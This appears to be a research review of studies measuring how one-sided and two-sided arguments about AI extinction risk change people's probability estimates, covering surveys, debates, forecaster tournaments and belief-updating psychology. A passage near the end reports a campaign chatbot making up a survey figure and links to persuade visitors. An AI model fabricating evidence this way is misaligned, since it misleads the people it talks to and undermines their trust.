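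Another question, about whether AI has a positive or negative impact on society, had the same wording both times. Doomsday readers moved 0.40 points towards the negative end of a five-point scale, while the other four groups moved slightly towards the positive end. The difference is about half a point and very unlikely to be chance. Doomsday readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. A long, one-sided text can clearly change opinions about AI in a single sitting, but a person can think AI is bad for society because of job losses or misinformation without giving extinction a higher probability.

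### When the readers are AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried one-sided passages on people who work in the field. The participants were 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. Each read one of four randomly assigned passages:

- An excerpt by Stuart Russell on why AI systems may not do what humans want
- Part of an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which warns mainly about other technologies
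- A vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- A WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which served as the baseline because it doesn't mention existential risk

The experts rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale before and after reading. Afterward, they agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Neither change was statistically significant, and the passages' effects didn't clearly differ. Although the paper has "P(doom)" in its title, this is again a measure of agreement, not a stated probability.

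Field suggests that the experts barely moved because they already hold settled views of AI, either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't. That is plausible, but the experiment was too small to test it well. Only 87 participants continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference in average change between two passages would have a standard error of about 0.24. An effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found would usually go undetected with so few participants.

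The experts also had counterarguments in mind, although the passages included none. Before reading, they rated nine statements, five of which were objections to worrying about AI, such as that people can always turn it off. When asked what was implausible about the reading, some participants raised their own objections. One complained that the passage naively extended a trend on a graph and ignored a possible plateau. Another saw no evidence in it, only the usual dramatic storytelling. For readers like these, leaving out counterarguments doesn't make the presentation one-sided, so a small change in their answers may already be closer to the combined effect of arguments and counterarguments than to the effect of the arguments alone.

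### Why the effects might differ

Only the Observatory's 6.8 points and AI Impacts' 1.3 points are in the same unit. Randomised experiments in which participants state a probability are hard to find, and the most recent study in which they do, at the Harvard event, was not randomised. Any explanation of the gap between the two figures is therefore partly guesswork, though several differences between the studies could each help explain it.

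One difference is that an argument in the AI Impacts survey could be as short as 55 words, while the Observatory's participants read or watched whole news items. Longer material can include more reasons, address more doubts and hold people's attention for longer. A commenter on the Observatory's summary who clicked through the articles and videos thought that longer ones went with larger changes, and asked for a plot of length against change. The effect of length is hard to separate from that of format, because videos and articles differ in other ways too.

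The speaker is one of those differences. The Observatory's surveys included a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking that seemed especially effective. One commenter credited Hawking's reputation as a genius, while another thought the writer James Barrat, who also appears in the clip, was a very good speaker. Fifty viewers per item is too few to tell which explanation is right. Trust in the outlet may matter too, since participants generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. But a respected source isn't always enough. Field's experts rated Russell's excerpt the most favourably of the four passages, yet it didn't clearly change their minds more than the others.

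Novelty may explain part of the gap. People learn much more from the first article they read about AI extinction risk than from the eleventh. The experts in Field's survey who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned, so they had the most to learn from the passages, but the sample was too small to show whether they changed their estimates more than the rest. If novelty matters, one-sided arguments should have become less persuasive since 2023 as warnings about AI became common, and the same material would now move people's estimates by less than 6.8 points.

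Some participants may also have raised their estimates to please the researcher. The purpose of the Observatory's surveys was easy to guess, because people gave a percentage, saw a warning about AI and then answered the same question again. AI Impacts used a similar sequence, but between the two estimates it asked questions that made it acceptable to disagree. Random assignment doesn't remove this pressure, because only people who have just seen five alarming headlines can guess what the study is about.

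If people raise their estimates partly because a one-sided text suggests that the researcher expects them to, adding counterarguments to balance it would remove that suggestion. Their estimates would then fall back towards the baseline even if the counterarguments persuaded nobody. Estimates could fall below the baseline if the text seemed to favour the other side. The counterarguments came last in the AI Impacts survey, so some participants may have taken them for the researchers' own opinion.

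## What happens when counterarguments are raised and answered

Participants in the AI Impacts survey who saw counterarguments read them last, and nobody answered them. In a live discussion, someone who believes the argument can reply to counterarguments. People have recorded their views before and after such exchanges at a Harvard talk, a public debate in Toronto and two long projects for forecasters. Average estimates rose at the talk, support for the argument fell slightly at the debate, and the forecasters barely persuaded each other.

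### The Harvard event

Nate Soares and Greg Kestin, who wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, were also the two people on stage. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, interviewed him about the book on 11 March 2026.

Soares first spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his arguments and raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. One counterargument was that large language models learn from human data, so they may be better than earlier kinds of AI at interpreting human goals and values. A forum reader had suggested nearly the same objection for the AI Impacts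 list. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after the event. They chose their probability from seven ranges, the lowest under 5% and the highest above 95%. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Range containing the median | 40–60% | 60–80% |
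| Chose 40% or higher | 57% | 65% |
| Very or completely confident in their answer | 17% | 28% |
| Strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 73% | 85% |

Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. If rises and falls had been equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about one time in 10,000. The 20-point rise in the median exaggerates the change, since the mean rose by only 6.4 points.

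More people gained confidence in their answer (31) than lost it (7), and those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. This is weak evidence, because an audience member who wanted to agree with the speaker would also have had a reason to raise both their estimate and their confidence rating.

### Newcomers and experts

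After the event, Kestin and Soares also asked people how much they had previously heard or read about the arguments for existential risk from AI. The less people said they had heard or read, the more their estimates rose. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Up | Same | Down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
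| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the arguments and whose estimate rose. Newcomers' estimates may have risen more because Soares told them more that they hadn't heard before. It seems less likely that they rose more just because they started lower, since familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event.

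People answered the familiarity question after the talk, so their reaction to the talk may have affected their answers. Someone who had just changed their mind might conclude that they hadn't known much beforehand, while someone whose opinion stayed the same might feel that they had already heard the arguments. Either reaction would make the pattern in the table look stronger. Asking about familiarity before the talk would have avoided this problem.

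Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. An "expert" here is someone who claimed to know the arguments for risk very well, which doesn't require technical work on AI. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the one about language models. But two people are very little evidence that the counterarguments lowered experts' estimates. If experts had been no different from the rest of the audience, there would still have been about a 13% chance that at least two of the ten would lower their estimates. The absence of any increase is stronger evidence that the event didn't raise experts' estimates, since on the same assumption it had only about a 1.5% chance of happening.

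### How far the Harvard result can be trusted

The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. People who come to hear an author may be more willing than others to accept the author's replies to counterarguments.

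The results cover only the 89 people who answered both surveys, half of the audience. Another 40 answered only the first, and some of them may have left because the talk didn't convince them. To cancel out the pattern among the 89, this group would have needed 23 more people whose estimates fell than people whose estimates rose, which is unlikely.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the rise came from the discussion. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher numbers after a talk about the danger, although the survey was anonymous. Being asked twice may also have changed some answers. Neither problem easily explains why newcomers changed their estimates so much more than experts did, unless newcomers were more eager to please the speaker.

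The study also has a conflict of interest, because Soares was measuring his own persuasiveness and Kestin had chosen the counterarguments. This probably didn't distort the analysis much, because the counts are simple. It matters more for what happened on stage, where a determined opponent might have picked harder objections or kept pressing them after a reply.

Most importantly, no audience heard Soares without the counterarguments. Thirteen minutes of Soares alone might have raised the Harvard audience's estimates by 3 points or by 12, rather than the 6.4 points observed. Georgiadis found a similar rise of 6.8 points with one-sided news items in 2023, but this doesn't show that counterarguments make no difference, because those participants started much lower, saw different material and hadn't volunteered to hear about the subject.

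### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 was on the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Max Tegmark of MIT and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued in favour, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a brief rebuttal. They then debated for about 40 minutes and made closing statements.

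Before the Munk debate on AI, 67% of the audience voted for the resolution and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. Recorded support was a few points lower afterwards, but it is unclear how far support fell, or whether it fell at all. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that the voting system broke down and the organisers collected the final votes by email. The debate video gave 61% in favour, and the organisers' later tally was 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of −3% and a win for the sceptics.

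The whole drop in support, from 67% to 64%, could have come from a difference in who answered the email. If nobody had changed their mind, but 50% of the resolution's opponents had replied and only 44% of its supporters had, support would have appeared to fall by that much. The actual response rates are unknown. Von Wendt, who supports the resolution and admits to being heavily biased, saw hints that support had fallen further. When the moderator asked for a show of hands, the people visible behind the stage were almost evenly divided. But they were only a small part of the audience, and nobody had counted their hands before the debate.

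The three-point fall in support doesn't show how many people in the audience changed their opinions. Munk Debates (2023) announced in a notice about press coverage that only 3 percent had, but support would have fallen by the same amount if 20% of the audience had switched from yes to no and 17% from no to yes. In that case, more than a third of the audience would have changed sides.

The vote can't be converted into a change in probability either, because it only records changes that cross each person's own threshold for voting yes. Someone could lower their estimate from 50% to 10% during the debate and still vote that AI poses an existential threat, because a 10% chance of catastrophe is a serious threat. Another person could switch sides after moving from 3% to 2%.

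Even if the fall was real, the counterarguments may have worked partly because the replies were incomplete. Mitchell argued that a superintelligent AI would be smart enough to understand what people really want. A commenter under von Wendt's article thought Tegmark and Bengio missed the chance to answer that an AI could understand people's goals and still not care about them. Von Wendt suspects that their case was difficult for newcomers, while everyone recognises the point that people have always feared new technology. He also suggests that LeCun benefited from appearing moderate next to Mitchell, since LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible but expected people to keep it under control.

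Another commenter thought the sceptics made the best points but moved towards Bengio's position anyway, because the commenter already knew and agreed with everything the sceptics said. This is the opposite of most of what von Wendt describes. It is one anecdote, but it fits the Harvard results, where people moved most if the case was new to them. A strong counterargument may have little effect on someone who has already taken it into account.

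### Four months of argument among forecasters

People may need more than an evening to work through a disagreement about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, it had 169 participants: 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They estimated the chances of various catastrophes, explained their reasons and tried to persuade each other, with incentives for both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

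The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) describes "minimal convergence of beliefs" after participants exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts. They disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. The later journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

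Karger and colleagues find the persistent disagreement puzzling if participants were carefully adjusting their estimates to new evidence. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will find out for decades who was right. As evidence for the second explanation, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These proponents also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts were. This may help explain why the proponents held on to high estimates, but it doesn't by itself explain why the superforecasters held on to low ones.

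The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. Other critics complained that team discussions had faded over time and that the tournament seemed to lack people with substantial expertise in machine learning.

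### Eight weeks on AI alone

The institute responded with a smaller project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks discussing AI with eleven people who were concerned about it. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's views. Most sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk.

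Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. They defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

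The concerned group's median estimate fell by a fifth and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, which still left the concerned group's median more than 160 times as high. The sceptics didn't clearly move in one direction, since their mean fell even though their median rose. Five of them raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting a sixth increase that only corrected a typing error.

Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised them. If rises and falls had been equally likely, all six would have moved in the same direction only about 3% of the time. But counterarguments may not explain most of the fall, because three of the six attributed their change to how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and many leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. Their estimates fell from 60%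 to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%, which accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in the group's mean. Discussion may have contributed, since one of the three mentioned thinking more deeply about regulation, but worried people outside the project may also have become more hopeful that spring.

Of the other three, one gave no reason. Another had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not meet the project's definition. That person's answer might not have fallen at all on a question that counted severe disempowerment along with extinction. Only the sixth gave a reason that sounds like a counterargument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

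Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Both knew, for example, that the sceptics thought that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone would be very hard, and that the concerned group pointed to rapid progress, the lack of a known way to make advanced AI share human goals, and companies' reasons to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

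Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with several steps, while concerned participants gave them more weight. Sceptics wanted to see AI systems behave dangerously, for instance by copying themselves and avoiding being shut down. Answering a theoretical objection with more theory is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that kind of reasoning in general.

A forecaster with a low estimate should also consider a large change unlikely. If she is consistent, her estimate today equals the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by their likelihood. If she now says 0.1%, she can give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or more, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. A sceptic can therefore expect to finish near her starting point without being stubborn.

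Changing the question changed the sceptics' estimates far more than eight weeks of debate did. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and also counted huge losses of population or well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would do serious harm and whether the harm would be bad enough to count under the original question.

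These results probably understate how far discussion can move ordinary people. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed strongly, and the sceptics were people whose estimates had been below 1% in the earlier tournament, so they had already encountered many of the arguments. In other fields, too, adversarial collaborators don't usually report a simple change of mind. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those surveyed reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

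### A chatbot that answers objections

Campaigners have also built a chatbot that replies to the reasons visitors give for doubting that AI could kill everyone. Visitors can rate how much a response changed their minds, up to "completely changed my mind". In principle, these ratings could show how well replies work against the objections people actually have.

The ratings are very weak evidence, because visitors choose whether to leave one, and those who do may not be typical. They also don't show each visitor's probability before and after. One person gave a zero because they were already convinced, while some AI safety researchers gave positive ratings although they presumably had little to change their minds about. A critic caught the chatbot making up a survey figure and links to support it, so even a sincere change of mind might rest on false information.

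### Separating the counterarguments from the replies

The Harvard event shows that people can hear counterarguments and still end with higher estimates than they started with. That result combines the effects of the talk, the counterarguments and the replies. The talk might have raised estimates by 10 points, the counterarguments lowered them by 8, and the replies raised them again by 4. Or the talk might have raised them by 6 points and the next 48 minutes had no effect. The answers in the two surveys would be nearly the same in either case.

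Estimates fell in the AI Impacts survey, where nobody answered the counterarguments, and rose at Harvard, where Soares replied to objections. Soares also had 13 uninterrupted minutes to make his case, while the survey's arguments were only a few sentences long. The Harvard audience had come to hear him, and a polite interviewer raised the objections. Any of these differences might matter more than his replies.

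Tegmark and Bengio could answer every objection in the Munk Debate, and support still seems to have slipped, which is a reason for caution about the effect of replies. But this doesn't show that the counterarguments outweighed the replies, because the emailed votes may have come from a different mix of people. The forecasting projects show that months of argument and reply can leave estimates almost unchanged, at least among people with settled views. To measure the replies' effect, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same argument and counterarguments and randomly choose who also gets the replies.

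## Why a counterargument can push an estimate below its starting point

Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments in the AI Impacts survey, 21 ended below their first estimate and only 7 ended above it. This is unexpected because a counterargument that only shows an argument to be weak should, it seems, return readers to their first estimate.

Some of the counterarguments may have contained separate reasons to think the risk is low. An estimate can also fall below its starting point without such reasons, in several ways, some of which are sensible. Most of the evidence for these comes from experiments on other subjects, such as elections, asset prices and the lengths of hidden sticks.

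### Undercutting and opposing counterarguments

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a reason for believing something. A wall's looking red is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the wall removes that reason without showing that the wall is another colour. Pollock called this an undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason for the opposite conclusion, such as a painter's word that she painted the wall white.

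A counterargument about AI can be undercutting, meaning it shows that an argument for extinction risk doesn't support its conclusion, or opposing, meaning it gives separate evidence that the risk is low.

By a rough count, three-quarters of the 20 counterarguments on the AI Impacts list only undercut the arguments they answer. The clearest case is the objection to the argument from expert opinion. AI Impacts says that most of the expert groups have not demonstrated forecasting skill, and that none is known to have shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. A reader who accepts this should give the experts' numbers little weight, but has learned nothing about AI. Similarly, one reply to the argument about powerful black boxes is that AI could be dangerous without doing enough harm to threaten humanity.

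The other quarter give some reason to expect things to go well. For example, AI Impacts responds to the argument that people will lose control by handing decisions to more competent machines. It notes that owning far superior software hasn't generally disempowered anyone, and that people could track which AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users. These points could reassure even someone who had never seen the original argument, which is a good test of whether a counterargument is opposing.

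The hardest counterarguments to classify are those that compare AI to something familiar. The argument about competent agents with bad goals also seems to apply to corporations, the argument about human values to anything that empowers people, and the argument about large impacts to electricity production. Strictly, these counterarguments undercut, because reasoning that would also make electricity producers an existential risk is unreliable. But a reader can easily go further and infer that since humanity has survived corporations, which are powerful and pursue their own goals, perhaps it will survive AI too. The reader is then treating an undercutting counterargument as opposing evidence, whether or not AI is enough like a corporation to justify the comparison.

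Some popular objections are neither undercutting nor opposing, because they don't address how likely extinction is. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and letting technology executives dominate policy discussions. This could be true even if the chance of extinction were 50%. In public debate, however, people often combine this objection with claims about probability. In a 2024 interview quoted in the paper, Melanie Mitchell called the loss of control over AI very unlikely, doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and complained that the subject takes attention from more important ones. Only her last point is about distraction, but a listener who agrees with it might give a lower probability to express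 impatience with the whole topic.

### The arithmetic in odds

Odds make it easier to see how far each kind of counterargument should move someone's estimate. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The median first answer in the AI Impacts survey was 11%, which gives odds of 0.11 ÷ 0.89, or about 0.124. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

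Suppose an argument has a ratio of 1.5 and an opposing counterargument has a ratio of 0.5.

| What the reader accepts | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.124 | 11% |
| The argument | 0.124 × 1.5 = 0.185 | 15.6% |
| The argument, then a complete undercutting of it | 0.124 × 1 = 0.124 | 11% |
| The argument and the opposing counterargument | 0.124 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.093 | 8.5% |
| The opposing counterargument and a complete undercutting of the argument | 0.124 × 0.5 = 0.062 | 5.8% |

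Even the best undercutting counterargument can't take this reader below the 11% starting point. An opposing counterargument needs a likelihood ratio below two-thirds to do so, though the reader can still find the original argument sound. A ratio of 0.8 would leave the reader at 12.9%. Opposing evidence therefore explains a reversal only when it is stronger than the original argument, and most of the AI Impacts counterarguments don't appear to contain any opposing evidence.

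Multiplying ratios is also correct only if each one is estimated given the evidence already counted. Two counterarguments that both compare AI to companies overlap, so together they should move a reader less than the product of their separate ratios implies. A commenter on the forum copy of AI Impacts' list raised the same problem about the arguments for risk.

### People who have already counted the argument

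The table assumes that the argument is new to the reader. Many people have already heard that machines smarter than humans might come to dominate humanity, and their first estimate reflects it. Reading the argument again gives them no reason to raise that estimate. If they then read a convincing objection they hadn't heard before, they should lower it, because it was partly based on the argument.

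If someone's starting estimate of 11% (odds of 0.124) already includes an argument that multiplies the odds by 1.5, their odds without it would have been 0.124 ÷ 1.5, or 0.082, which is a probability of 7.6%. A counterargument that completely undercuts the argument should lower their estimate to that level. If half of a group has already counted the argument and the other half has never heard it, the group's average will fall below its starting point even though nobody has reasoned badly.

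| | First answer | After the argument | After the argument and its undercutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the argument | 11% | 15.6% | 11% |
| Had already counted it | 11% | 11% | 7.6% |
| Average | 11% | 13.3% | 9.3% |

Indirect evidence suggests that people come to these surveys with reasons in mind. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. In an earlier survey, 59% had agreed with it and 26% had disagreed. In the new survey, enough of those who disagreed explained why in their own words that the researchers could sort their explanations into recurring themes. Some people have therefore already taken the counterarguments into account.

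The AI Impacts counts partly fit this explanation. With counterarguments, far fewer people kept their first estimate and far more lowered it, as should happen if many had already taken the argument into account and only the objections were new to them. However, people new to the argument should have raised their estimates without counterarguments and left them unchanged with counterarguments. The share who raised their estimates should therefore have been smaller with counterarguments, but it was hardly smaller. The smaller group had only 40 people, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

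This is the most clearly reasonable of the explanations that don't require opposing evidence, provided that the person's first estimate relied on the argument being countered. Someone whose 11% estimate comes from worrying about engineered viruses has no reason to lower it after learning that elephants don't dominate beetles. If the explanation is correct, estimates should fall below their starting point mainly among people who already knew the argument but not the objections to it.

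### Weak arguments that lower belief

A weak argument can also reduce belief in its own conclusion. Psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman called this the weak evidence effect. According to Brown University (2011), they asked some people how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Others first read that a bill with a $250 tax credit for buying such a car had passed the Senate. This second group gave lower estimates, although a separate group rated the credit as evidence in favour.

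The effect also appeared when money was at stake. Scharfenberg (2011), in *The "Weak Evidence Effect"*, describes an experiment conducted about a month before the 2010 midterm elections. The 98 participants could take a certain $10 or gamble on receiving $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives. The gamble was worth more on average for anyone who put the chance of a Republican win above a third. People who had read that one Republican candidate in Colorado had won a newspaper's endorsement were less willing to gamble than people who hadn't.

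Fernbach and his colleagues think people concentrate on the cause they have just read about and forget the others. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, a later paper that builds on their work, describes experiments in which people learned about invented categories, such as a type of star, and what caused their features. In one version, a known cause produced a feature 40% of the time by itself, and other causes together produced it 75% of the time. The feature should therefore appear with probability 1 − (0.6 × 0.25), or 85%, when the known cause is present, and 75% when it is absent. Someone who forgets the other causes will answer 40% when the known cause is present, which is lower than the correct answer for when it is absent. Participants did tend to neglect the other causes, but they came close to the correct answers when the experimenters told them whether those causes were present.

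The same mistake could lower an estimate of extinction. A person's first answer of 11% might cover misuse, war between AI-armed states and machines that escape control. After reading the second species argument and the objections to it, they might consider only machines escaping control and answer 4%, even though the other routes to extinction haven't become less likely. If this is what happens, estimates should fall most after arguments about a single route, and fall less when people are reminded of the others.

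On its own, this explanation doesn't easily account for the main round of the AI Impacts survey, where people read short arguments without counterarguments and raised their estimates slightly more often than they lowered them. It works only if people found the arguments strong enough until the counterarguments made them look weak.

### Inferring that no better argument exists

People who show the weak evidence effect may be reasoning sensibly. Someone who wants to persuade will normally use the best evidence they have, so a weak case suggests that no strong one exists. Several commenters made this point under *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, a forum post about the research. One added that a $250 credit might itself be bad news for electric cars, because it shows that Congress is willing to give them only token support.

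A job reference that praises a candidate only for being punctual and polite can also make an employer think less of the candidate. Ulrike Hahn and her co-workers built a version of Bayes' theorem to describe such faint praise. It includes how strongly the listener assumes that the speaker would have mentioned anything else worth mentioning. If that assumption is strong, a mildly positive remark can rationally lower the listener's opinion.

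Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that researchers could offer a strong argument for extinction if AI is going to cause it, and a 40% chance that they could if it isn't. If the counterarguments convince the reader that there is no strong argument, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5. The reader should then lower their estimate of the probability of extinction from 11% to 5.8%, even though the counterarguments only undercut the argument the reader was given.

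The experimental evidence on this inference is mixed. Fernbach and colleagues report in their abstract that their second experiment ruled it out as the explanation for their results. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, found strong signs of it in a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. Participants judged whether the sticks averaged more than five inches after a contestant who could see all five showed them one. Some contestants would earn a reward if the participant answered "longer", and others had the opposite incentive.

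A six-inch stick is slightly longer than the midpoint, so at face value it supports "longer", unless it is the longest one the contestant had, in which case the others are probably short. Before judging, all 723 participants said which stick they would expect a contestant to show. Among the 485 who expected the strongest evidence, weak evidence backfired, and the average judgement was 34.7 on a slider where 50 was neutral. Among the 238 who didn't expect it, the average was 50.1.

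This difference is large, but Barnett and colleagues didn't assign people's expectations at random, so those who expected the strongest evidence may have been paying more attention. Every participant also had to think about the contestants' tactics just before judging their evidence, which may have made suspicion more common than in an ordinary survey. Both sets of findings can be right if people sometimes forget other causes and sometimes reason about the speaker's motives.

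Whether it is reasonable to infer that no better arguments exist depends on how the argument was chosen. AI Impacts gave each person one of its eleven texts and did not try to show everyone the best one. Participants who knew this would have had little reason to make the inference, but it would have been sensible for anyone who wrongly assumed that the researchers had picked their strongest argument. If this inference explains the fall in estimates, the fall should disappear when people learn that their text was chosen at random from a longer list.

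Barnett and colleagues also tested a model in which evidence counts in favour of a claim only if it reaches a minimum strength, and otherwise counts against it. The idea comes from the psychologist Craig McKenzie's research on cases such as jury trials, and in the stick game the model fitted the answers nearly as well as their preferred one. It implies that weak counterarguments should also backfire and raise people's estimates of extinction risk. Estimates fell in the AI Impacts survey, so the model applies there only if most participants thought better of the counterarguments than the forum reader who called them consistently bad.

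### Reading the counterarguments last

In the AI Impacts survey, counterarguments came after the argument, and people often give the latest information too much weight. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed an influential model in which people adjust their current belief each time they meet new evidence. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) explains that the model includes a contrast effect, in which negative evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive evidence raises it less. When the evidence is mixed, the model predicts that the last item will have much more influence than earlier ones.

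*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that people gave extra weight to the last piece of evidence when the pieces conflicted, and that the effect was larger when the pieces differed more in strength. It persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

A simple version of the model shows how the order of the texts could produce a reversal. Suppose an argument moves people a fifth of the way from their current estimate to 100%, and a counterargument moves them a fifth of the way to zero. Somebody who starts at 50% goes up to 60% after the argument, then down to 48% after the counterargument. In the opposite order, they go down to 40% and then up to 52%. Either way, their final estimate has moved from 50% in the direction of the text they read last.

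This works much less well for people who start low. The same argument would raise an 11% estimate to 28.8%, and the same counterargument would lower it only to 23%. If the two texts are equally strong in this sense, only people who start above about 44% end up below their starting point. Half of the participants in the AI Impacts survey started at 11% or lower. Their estimates could still have fallen below their starting points if the counterarguments were much stronger than the argument, but then the order of the texts would not be the main cause.

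The last item people read has the clearest extra influence when they update after each item, but the survey also asked for a new estimate only after participants had read everything. Order may have contributed to the fall, but it is a poor explanation for all of it. If order does matter, the biggest falls should be among people with high first answers, and putting the counterarguments before the argument should weaken or reverse the effect.

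Readers have no good reason to give a text extra weight just because it came last, unless its position is informative. It can be, since many writers raise an opposing view first and end with their own.

### Taking the layout as a hint

Participants may also have used the counterarguments to guess what answer the researchers expected, without thinking much about their content. The published list puts the objections under the heading "selected counterarguments", which suggests that there are others. Someone who skimmed the page could reasonably think the argument had known flaws.

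A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that the "mere existence of a counterargument" might have its own effect. The reader proposed printing a response after each counterargument to try to cancel that effect, but said this might just flip the result again. AI Impacts hasn't reported testing the idea.

The high ratings for the control argument about music are a hint that presentation matters. If people respond to the label on an argument, they may respond to the label on a counterargument too. But this is weak evidence, because people may have rated the text highly only because it argued well about music.

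Learning that an argument has critics can be a sensible reason to trust it less, particularly for someone who can't judge the matter alone. But the more often sound arguments attract critics, the less this information is worth. Nearly every public claim about the future has critics, and AI Impacts printed counterarguments under all ten arguments on its list, good and bad, so a large fall for that reason alone would be a mistake. If the layout is responsible for the fall, an irrelevant counterargument should lower estimates about as much as a good one. The opposing-evidence and already-counted explanations both imply that the counterargument's content matters, so an experiment would need to vary it.

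### Research on two-sided messages

For decades, communication researchers have compared how well one-sided and two-sided messages persuade. Their most useful distinction is between two-sided messages that answer the objections they mention and those that don't. A 1987 meta-analysis by Sally Jackson and Mike Allen found that messages that answered objections persuaded best, followed by one-sided messages, then messages that left objections unanswered. *Testing a model of message sidedness* reports three replications that found the same ranking across 17 messages.

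Using many messages matters because an experiment with one pair of texts can't show whether an effect comes from presenting both sides or from something particular to those texts, such as an unusually good objection. Most studies of arguments about AI have this weakness.

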